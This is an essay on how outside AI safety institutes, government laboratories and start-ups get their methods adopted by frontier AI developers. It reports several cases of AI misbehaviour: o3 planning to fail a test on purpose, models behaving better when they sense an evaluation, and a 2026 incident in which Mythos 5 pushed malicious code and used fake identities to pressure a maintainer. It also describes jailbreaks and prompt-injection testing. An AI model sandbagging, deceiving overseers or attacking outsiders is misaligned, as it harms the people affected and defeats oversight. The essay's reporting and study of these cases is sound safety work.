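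There are other reasons to treat the estimates with caution. Torben Schubert, one of the four economists, worked at a Fraunhofer institute as well as at Lund University when Comin and colleagues published the first version in 2018. The estimates are favorable to his employer, which doesn't make them wrong, but outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis because the contract records are confidential. Fraunhofer itself warns readers of its impact studies not to treat the results as precise. The contracts still probably increased German firms' sales, but an AI company that buys a safety method may not see the same benefit.

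### Four institutes that work on AI

No AI safety institute works quite like Fraunhofer. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and FAR.AI come closest, but none began as a business funded by commissions, and METR takes no money from AI companies.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, though companies let it use their models for free. It arguably has the widest influence of the four. METR developed an early version of the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. METR notes that many developers, including fierce competitors, have since adopted policies based on this idea. Several have since weakened their policies, and METR could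 not stop them.

FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, does some paid consulting and specialises in attacking safeguards to find their weaknesses. When its researchers tested GPT-5 before release, they got past all the real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before launch. FAR.AI also built a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, such as extremist views. Many leading models tried when simply asked. FAR.AI showed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer models from all three made far fewer attempts, with some rates falling by more than 50 percentage points, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

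Supporters of independent institutes hope for results like this, in which one small organisation seems to have improved three competitors' models within months. FAR.AI credits its disclosure for fixes at OpenAI and Google. But each new model differs from the last in many ways, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop FAR.AI caused. FAR.AI also can't insist on a fix. Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, it makes recommendations and the client decides what to do about them.

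Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that launched in October 2024, mostly makes tools for people who examine AI systems. Its tool Docent helps users search long records of what an agent did. In an appeal for donations, Transluce reported that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo, and that the tool had been used in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. About a fifth of Transluce's funding was earned revenue. A tool may be the easiest thing for an outsider to get adopted, because the developer can try it on its own records without waiting for the outsider to run the analysis.

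Apollo Research is now the most commercial of the four. It studies scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal duties for a new project. In its first year, it had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit, and raised money from investors. Apollo said it made the change because demand for its work was growing and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). To protect its mission, it reserved a board seat for a director independent of both the company and its funders.

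Apollo Research's dealings with OpenAI closely resemble Fraunhofer's repeat orders. Before launching a service that lets customers retrain its models, OpenAI had Apollo attack it. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) describes the next job, testing the o1 model before its release that year. A joint study of training against scheming came in 2025, and then further research on how training changes a model's motives. A four-month pilot followed in November 2026, with six Apollo staff working inside OpenAI.

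### Training a model not to scheme

The joint study is probably the best-documented case of an outside institute and a frontier developer working together on an alignment method. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming is hard to measure because a model that was good at it would hide it, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model came across a document implying that it would not be deployed if it scored too high on a chemistry test. In its private reasoning, the model planned to get enough questions wrong to keep its score under the limit.

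The training technique, deliberative alignment, was OpenAI's own. A developer writes down some principles and trains a model to reason about them before it acts. Here the principles were to take no covert actions, to be open about its reasoning, and to report conflicts in its instructions instead of quietly settling them. The model first worked through training problems with the principles in view. The researchers kept the good answers and trained it to reason in the same way without seeing the principles. They then strengthened the habit with reinforcement learning, using a second model with access to the principles as the grader.

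The researchers tested the trained models on more than 180 scenarios across 26 evaluations, all deliberately unlike the training problems. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal and then applied the same training. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further attacks still brought out some misbehaviour.

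However, the models often recognised the tests and wrote in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested, and more if they believed they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise still acts covertly 13% of the time. If it recognises 97% of the tests, the measured rate will be 3% of 13%, or about 0.4%, although its behaviour towards real users has not improved. Such a high recognition rate seems unlikely, but a lower one would still make the measured rate misleading. This remains a concern, because Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that models can start reasoning at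 length about oversight during ordinary frontier training, and that they appear better aligned when they do.

Neither organisation seems to have announced using this training in a model on sale. The versions of o3 and o4-mini in the study were experimental. OpenAI said at the time that it had also trained GPT-5 to deceive less, for instance by teaching it to acknowledge its limits, but that was different training. As far as outsiders can tell, the method worked at frontier scale but was not deployed, whereas Anthropic built its own fix for blackmail into its next generation of models. OpenAI may have used the training without saying so, or it may have reasonably decided that it did not yet know whether the training worked.

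The collaboration still produced a paper that cast doubt on OpenAI's own technique, which an in-house team might not have done. A company with a thirtyfold improvement to report has a strong incentive to stop looking for problems with it, while Apollo specialises in looking for them. OpenAI deserves credit for putting its name to the paper.

Apollo's tests have been used more widely than the training. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because the model deceived so often when deception was useful. Anthropic trained the model further before launch and published the advice in its system card. Apollo reports in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies that year. This evidence suggests that outside institutes have had more success getting assurance methods used than alignment methods. That makes sense,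 because a developer can act on a test result without giving outsiders access to its training process.

### A handful of clients

Fraunhofer works for thousands of firms. A client that paid it €5 million a year would provide about 0.5% of its income from industry, so it can afford to lose one. Frontier AI institutes have far fewer potential clients. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and there are few others. An institute that earned its contract income equally from five such companies would lose a fifth of it if one of them took offence and left.

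When clients are few, they can also dictate terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. OpenAI wasn't paying METR, but METR needed the access. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish, which is easier for an organisation that gets most of its money elsewhere. Disguising clients, as Fraunhofer does, would not help here either, because with five possible companies, most readers in the field could guess which one a report was about.

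The clients are also unusually capable. Fraunhofer is an important source of know-how for small and medium-sized companies that have no research department. A frontier developer has some of the best AI researchers in the world, so it can easily absorb an outside method, but it can often build its own instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives other reasons for using outsiders: they can confirm the company's safety claims, catch its blind spots and increase trust. Such a second opinion is useful, but it gives institutes more of a role in checking models than in changing how companies train them.

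Developers compete with institutes for staff, too, which weakens the claim that institutes keep expertise together. In its first year, Apollo lost some promising candidates to industry because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. Its leaders also spent much of their time raising money, and were still doing so at the end of 2024.

Having so few clients has one advantage. An AI institute that persuaded three or four developers to adopt a technique would reach a large share of chatbot users, whereas Fraunhofer would have to persuade thousands of firms before most German factories used a new welding technique. Each AI contract therefore matters far more, which is a good reason for philanthropists to support institutes that could not survive on contracts alone.

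Apollo has responded to the shortage by looking for customers elsewhere. Its product Watcher monitors coding agents and can block a dangerous action as it happens, and Apollo plans to sell such tools to the many companies that use agents as well as the few that develop them. This could bring in a broad customer base like Fraunhofer's. It could also protect people by putting a safety method to use on working agents. But a bank that buys Watcher can only control what the agent does on the bank's systems, and has no say in how OpenAI trains the next one.

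Governments are the other new customers. The UK's AI Safety Institute hired Apollo to develop tests for deception, and METR and Transluce both have contracts with the European AI Office. FAR.AI announced in *From Discovery to Deployment* that it will assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from general-purpose AI for the European Commission. A government has less reason than a developer to want a flattering result. It can pass a law if a developer refuses to cooperate, and it can also hire the researchers itself.

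## The case for government laboratories

A government can also give safety researchers it employs directly access to classified information. An AI company can't easily judge whether its chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the details that matter are classified. Most of the people who know those details work for the state or its contractors, and they couldn't share them with OpenAI if they took a job there.

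Government laboratories don't sell chatbots or depend on clients, whereas contract institutes do depend on clients. They can also spend public money on work that nobody would order. In October 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study that probably no company would have paid for. It found that data filtering in open-weight protein models worked, but would not necessarily survive further training by someone who had downloaded the model.

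This is a good argument for doing research in government laboratories, but a developer still has to use the results. The United States has been trying to get research from its laboratories into use since 1980, mostly outside AI.

### Cooperative agreements

American officials have argued since the 1940s about who should own what public laboratories invent. A wartime commission warned that inventions open to everyone would go unused, because no manufacturer would build a factory for a product that its competitors could copy. The Justice Department disagreed in 1947, arguing that the public should not have to pay a monopolist for inventions it had already funded. In 1980 Congress sided with the commission. It made technology transfer a duty of every federal laboratory and let government-run laboratories grant exclusive licences.

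The main legal instrument is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. Congress created it in 1986 and extended it in 1989 to laboratories that contractors run for the government. The company can pay the laboratory, which can contribute staff, equipment and know-how but not money.

*Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the laboratory may assign rights in the results to the company. For inventions by laboratory staff, the company can choose an exclusive licence within an agreed field, and the government keeps the right to use the invention for free. An exclusive licence for a jailbreak filter would be as unfortunate here as under a Fraunhofer contract, though a company could decline it.

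Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) already cover some AI work. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI safety consortium and required its more than 200 members to sign a CRADA.

### What the national laboratories achieved

Federal research has contributed to antibiotics, computers and microwaves, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), but these successes don't show whether the reforms of the 1980s helped. *Privatizing R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 1999) examined 23 laboratories that belonged to the Department of Energy between 1977 and 1997, including the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Government reviews and the press had mostly judged the reforms a failure.

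The two economists found that the laboratories had started with far fewer patents per research dollar than the average university but had roughly caught up. Because an organisation told to patent more can simply patent worse ideas, the economists also counted how often later patents cited each one. Citations per university patent had fallen substantially as the number of patents grew, while citations per laboratory patent had held steady or risen slightly.

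A patent is closer to a published paper than to adoption, however, and the licensing figures are much less impressive. In 1996 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent less than 12% as much on research as the 13 leading laboratories combined. The next year it earned $21.2 million from licences, while they earned $7.5 million. Per research dollar, MIT's advantage was at least:

(21.2 / 7.5) / 0.12 ≈ 24

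This comparison is partly unfair to the laboratories, because licensing income can arrive a decade after the licence and weapons research is hard to sell. But even if these factors explain most of the gap, the laboratories were still well behind after allowing for them.

Livermore's experience suggests that money alone doesn't fix this. It received $55 million for joint work with industry in 1994 and ran almost 200 projects around that time, most of them small. Its officials came to feel that the projects distracted staff from the laboratory's main work. Jaffe and Lerner found more commercial activity at laboratories that had stayed focused and faster improvement at those that had changed contractors, but a sample of 23 laboratories is too small to be confident about either pattern.

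After Republicans won control of Congress, some of them asked whether CRADAs were "corporate welfare", and in 1995 Congress cut the programme sharply. Livermore dropped most projects that had little to do with its mission. It kept a few big ones, including work with two other laboratories on printing computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Intel and two other chipmakers were contributing $250 million to that work over three years. About two decades later, extreme ultraviolet machines were printing the most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. A public laboratory can evidently wait a long time for a result if a new Congress doesn't cut its funding first.

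The best evidence on how results reach companies comes from *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003). It covers 220 company laboratories that worked with federal laboratories or agencies, owned by 115 firms in industries such as chemicals and motor vehicles. Company laboratories with a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) patented more, spent more of their own money on research and paid more to federal laboratories. Among those without one, patenting stayed about the same and only government-funded research grew, mostly because of direct subsidies.

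Companies that sign CRADAs may already be more motivated than others, so the agreements may account for only part of the benefit. Adams and colleagues think the agreements work because both sides have to commit staff and money. If so, a government laboratory that only publishes a safety test will achieve less than one that works on the test with a developer's engineers.

### The nuclear classifier

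Anthropic's filter for nuclear weapons queries is a good example of such joint work, although the company's account doesn't mention a CRADA. Anthropic's partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency's experts began attacking Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

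After a year of this, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier that could label conversations as they happened. The work needed both organizations, because Anthropic could not have written the list and the NNSA had no chatbot on which to use the classifier.

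Testing the classifier was awkward, because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the agency to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, the agency checked the labels, and they repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

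Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. From these figures one can work out roughly how many of the prompts were harmless. Every error was a missed weapons query, so if h is the share of prompts that were about weapons:

h × 5.2% = 3.8%

This makes h about 73%, so only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless nuclear conversations would have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The test was a sensible start, but it was much too small to show that the classifier wouldn't flag harmless conversations with students and engineers.

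The classifier produced some false alarms on live traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier was monitoring only a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experiment, which is more than a single trial but not clearly routine use. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Adoption would be voluntary, and each developer would still have to do the work itself.

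The two partners' interests overlapped somewhat. Anthropic hopes to extend the use of Claude across the Department of Energy's research, and lists the classifier among their past projects. If the department comes to rely on Claude for its own science, it will stand to lose from a bad report about Claude.

### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its most widely used product is probably Inspect, which it released in May 2024 as free software for testing AI models. The tester supplies the tasks, chooses a scoring method, and decides how the model may attempt the tasks, for instance with or without software tools. Inspect can then run the same test on models from different companies. METR switched to Inspect from its own testing software. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect. In Petri, one AI model invents a situation and plays all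 the people and software in it, to see how another model behaves. Anthropic has used Petri to test its own models before release.

Like Transluce's Docent, Inspect spread because anyone could try it without negotiating a contract. A company could have written it too, but competitors might have hesitated to build their tests on a rival's software.

The institute also attacks developers' safeguards and tells the developers what it finds. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI changed the system in response to some and retrained its classifiers in response to others. The same month, Anthropic said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which led it to restructure its safeguards rather than apply a patch that would have stopped only that attack. These accounts come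 from the companies themselves, but they had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products.

Government laboratories have serious difficulty matching company pay. The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff up to about £145,000, which is a lot for a British civil servant but far less than a frontier developer can offer. It has still attracted people from the leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind to be its chief scientist and has since started a nonprofit called Resolution. The United States tried to solve the pay problem decades ago by having contractors run its national laboratories, which freed the laboratories from civil service rules. This was also meant to protect the laboratories from politics, but Jaffe and Lerner note that it never did.

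### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of the institute's own tests went wrong. Its researchers had set AI agents a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. They gave the agents internet access so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do without them. On 28 July security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic.

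UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of an alert, but the misbehaviour had started three days earlier.

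The institute accepted part of the blame. Nobody had monitored the runs live, and a mistake in the instructions for some of them had made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits. It also admitted being too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Private evaluators make such mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet.

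Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers took the model's working notes from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model carry on with a simulator in place of the internet. After about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

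They concluded that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning it finds bad reasons to believe it is allowed to do whatever completes the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.

The institute's researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios using their own version of Petri, so they were now investigating Claude with software that Anthropic had built on Inspect. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

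| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test, a problem Apollo also had in its work with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

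Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on the same day in October and treated the episode as serious. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement in newer models. They could disagree in public because a few researchers on each side had read the same unredacted transcripts. The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

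UK AISI's testing depended on the developers' consent. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more unsanctioned attacks than from earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model anyway, which may have been reasonable, since the institute had switched off filters designed to block such attacks. But if the release had been reckless, the institute could have done little except publish its findings, and OpenAI could have refused to let it test the next model.

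### Washington's institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness.

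This was much gentler than what happened to CRADAs in 1995, and the testing continued. That summer, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day of hearing about them. No other outside finding described so far reached users that fast, though fixing a flaw is a much smaller change than adopting a new method.

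CAISI can't order a company to fix anything, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer may therefore have reasons to cooperate with CAISI that it wouldn't have with a nonprofit. But this pressure depends on who is in office. A law could make access more predictable, for instance by licensing evaluators, though a later Congress could repeal it.

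### The UK biosecurity laboratory

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and credits for its models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, which may let it pay more than the civil service does. When it announced the lab, the government did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years the public money has to last.

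By the announced figures, up to two-thirds of the laboratory's resources could come from two AI companies, none of it in cash. The laboratory can't pay a biologist's salary with credits or spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's model. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value. But few public laboratories could afford to use frontier models that much, and this access is useful for finding a dangerous virus regardless of who supplies it.

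The companies' share of the laboratory's resources would matter more if the laboratory had to judge their products, which is not among its first tasks. Those tasks are also unlikely to produce new methods for aligning or testing chatbots. But a laboratory that uses Claude and ChatGPT every day to study dangerous viruses may well be among the first to notice if one of them becomes too helpful to an attacker. It would then have to report a problem with the product of a company that supplies up to a third of its resources.

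## The case for university spinouts and start-ups

One reason to expect more from start-ups than from other outsiders is that a start-up runs out of money if nobody adopts its method, while a government laboratory can publish a good method, move on to the next project and keep its budget. Supporters of start-ups, however, usually rely on two other arguments.

One argument for spinouts and start-ups is that founders know things their papers leave out. People who had built a working data filter, for example, could probably have said why the one for gpt-oss failed. The other argument is that a product comes with support. Researchers have no duty to update a paper on jailbreaks when new attacks make it out of date, but a company with paying customers has to keep up with attackers and fix its own bugs.

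People often use "spinout" loosely for any small company full of researchers. Gray Swan is a true spinout because its founders set it up to sell research they had done at Carnegie Mellon University. Goodfire, the best-known interpretability company, is not a university spinout. According to Goodfire, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team, and its other two founders came from a recruiting start-up. If Goodfire succeeds, that will be evidence that researchers can take knowledge out of one AI company and sell it to others, but it will be little evidence about university spinouts.

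### Which discoveries become companies

Very few academic discoveries turn into companies, and it is hard to tell why some do. A cure for a common disease will attract founders, investors and famous colleagues together, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects. Marx and Hsu (2022) addressed this problem in *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science* by using "twins", cases in which two teams made the same discovery at about the same time.

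To find twins, they searched the scientific literature from 1955 to 2017 for pairs of papers that came out within a year of each other, had no authors in common and shared half of their later citations. They kept a pair if later authors cited both papers side by side in the same brackets, which suggests that other scientists couldn't decide who deserved the credit. This left 23,851 papers. Suppose the chance that team A starts a company depends on the team's traits and on the commercial potential of its discovery:

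chance(A) = β × traits(A) + potential

Team B made the same discovery, so its potential is the same and disappears when one subtracts B's equation from A's:

chance(A) − chance(B) = β × (traits(A) − traits(B))

Marx and Hsu counted a discovery as commercialised if one of its authors was also an inventor on a start-up's patent for it, or led a project funded by a federal small-business grant. Just under 1% of the papers (228) met this definition.

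In an ordinary comparison, papers from places with more venture capital were more likely to lead to start-ups. Among twin papers, that link disappeared, and the prestige of the authors and their university made no measurable difference. The chance of a start-up was about four percentage points higher if someone on the team had previously worked with a "star", a scientist who had repeatedly turned research into start-ups, and nearly ten points higher if a star was on the team. Teams that spanned several fields were also somewhat more likely to start a company.

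Investors seem to gather where the promising discoveries are, while people learn how to start a company from one another. This fits the argument about know-how fairly well, although the know-how here is about business, not the method itself.

I would not lean on it heavily for AI, however.

A scientist who already plans to start a company may recruit a star for that reason, and Marx and Hsu warn against reading their results as causal. The results also depend on only 436 papers, from discoveries that one team commercialised and the other did not. When they split the sample by field, no factor was statistically significant outside the life sciences. Starting a company also doesn't mean that its product will be adopted, since many start-ups never sell much.

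### From paper to customer

In July 2023 a team that included Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon published a way of generating jailbreaks automatically. The attacks worked on open-weight models and often on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, even though the researchers had no access to the chatbots' internals. A year later they published a defence that trains a model to interrupt its internal processing when it is heading towards a harmful answer, so nobody has to anticipate each new attack. Other researchers later got past the defence by spreading a harmful request over several messages.

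Kolter and Fredrikson's company, Gray Swan, began by attacking models on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to Informa Connect's *Gray Swan AI*. It also runs the Arena, an ongoing public competition to break AI models. In one 2025 contest, participants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. A developer would struggle to organise testing on that scale itself. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, counts 11 recent system cards that cite the company. Link was writing for Gray Swan, but anyone can check the system cards, and that many citations are good evidence that developers use the company routinely.

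Developers have been much keener on Gray Swan's tests than on its defence. None appears to have announced training its own models with the method from the 2024 paper. For protection, Gray Swan now sells a filter called Cygnal, which blocks behaviour that breaks rules the customer sets, and markets it to businesses, for instance through the data company Snowflake. Developers also used Apollo's tests more widely than the training it had studied.

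Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Gray Swan is therefore an imperfect example of an outsider winning over a developer with a good product, though it has worked for four other developers.

Robust Intelligence came out of Harvard. In 2018 the computer scientist Yaron Singer, Singer's student Kojin Oshiba and two colleagues showed that small changes in what borrowers report about themselves could fool a model that grades loans. They also showed that a different way of training made the model harder to fool. Singer and Oshiba founded the company the next year. It sold software that tested other companies' models for such failures, and later a filter for chatbots. JPMorgan Chase, Expedia and the US Department of Defense became customers.

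Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and built its technology into a product called AI Defense. Early in 2025 the team, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tested R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 50 harmful prompts, and R1 blocked none of them. The result was a useful warning to Cisco's customers. However, no frontier developer seems to have said that it uses AI Defense on its own models.

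The technical university ETH Zurich has produced several such companies. One of them, Invariant Labs, helped ETH researchers build AgentDojo, a free test published in 2024. It gives an AI agent 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email or paying bills, and hides instructions meant to hijack the agent in the material it reads. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported testing a version of Claude with AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one developed with British testers succeeded 81%. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta have also tested their own defences on AgentDojo, though a research paper is weaker evidence of routine use than a series of system cards.

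Invariant's commercial product was a set of controls for businesses that build agents. Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, bought the company in June 2025. It had bought another ETH spinout, DeepCode, in 2020. Martin Vechev, an ETH professor, co-founded both spinouts. Marx and Hsu would call a serial founder like Vechev a star.

Lakera, also in Zurich, took a similar path, though it was not a typical spinout because its founders came from industry. It sold a filter to businesses such as Dropbox, and the security firm Check Point bought the company in 2025.

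### Goodfire

Goodfire is a harder test of the start-up route, because interpretability has so far had little use in production systems and a business can't switch it on like a filter. The company still raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025, with Anthropic among the backers. In February 2026 it announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Goodfire's platform looks for flaws in a model during training and monitors the model once it is in use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company says it halved a model's false statements in one project. But much of its best-known work has been on biology. The Arc Institute, an early collaborator, used Goodfire's tools to study what its DNA model Evo 2 had learned, and Goodfire is working with the Mayo Clinic on genomics models. A hospital has good reason to pay for this work, since a model may have learned something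 about disease that doctors don't know, but it has much less reason to care whether a chatbot schemes against its developer.

Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to work out why OpenAI's agents had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation to acquire it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. Goodfire agreed instead to place researchers inside OpenAI, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

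A high price does not prove that the science works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. In a 26,000-word post, Cammarata argued that neural networks may be less tangled than they look. For example, one neuron in an old image-recognition model had seemed hopelessly muddled because it responded to both cars and cats, but Cammarata found that it was detecting a V shape common to both.

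*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports doubts from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. If Hilton is roughly right, OpenAI was considering paying $5 billion mostly for what Goodfire might discover later.

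### Who pays for what

The main objection to this route is that customers pay start-ups for filters on business software, but hardly ever to align a frontier model. A bank, for example, wants to stop its chatbot from leaking account details. Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, and at most five of them are the developers it began with.

Investors make the pull stronger. If they expect a company to be worth ten times its annual sales, Goodfire would need sales of $125 million a year to justify a valuation of $1.25 billion, or $25 million from each of five frontier developers. At $5 billion it would need $100 million from each, enough for a developer to hire a large interpretability team of its own. A start-up with such a valuation more or less has to find other customers.

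Defenders of spinouts and start-ups reply that those customers pay for deeper research, and the argument has some merit. PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* reports that Goodfire uses the same platform for its own research and for its clients. An improvement made for a hospital may therefore also help with a chatbot. Gray Swan trains its filter on attacks from the Arena, so it has a commercial reason to keep running contests that also expose weaknesses in frontier models. Altman took a particular interest in the person who studied cats and cars in an obsolete image model, although no client would have ordered that study.

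But revenue may not have paid for that study. Goodfire has raised $207 million from investors in three rounds and does not seem to have published its sales. So far, its research is better evidence that venture capital can support deep work than that customers can. While it lasts, venture capital resembles base funding, except that investors want a large return. If frontier developers don't buy enough, Goodfire will come under pressure to do more genomics and less alignment.

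The objection is therefore mostly right about alignment methods, since none of these companies is publicly known to have got its own training method into a frontier model. It is less convincing about assurance methods, because Gray Swan's tests reached the leading developers while the company was also selling filters to other customers.

### When someone buys the company

Larger security companies bought Robust Intelligence, Invariant and Lakera, and this probably spread their methods. Cisco, which bought Robust Intelligence, already sells to a huge number of businesses, many of which would never have bought from a small start-up, and it earns more when more of them use Robust Intelligence's filter. The method still reaches only the businesses that deploy AI, not the companies that train it.

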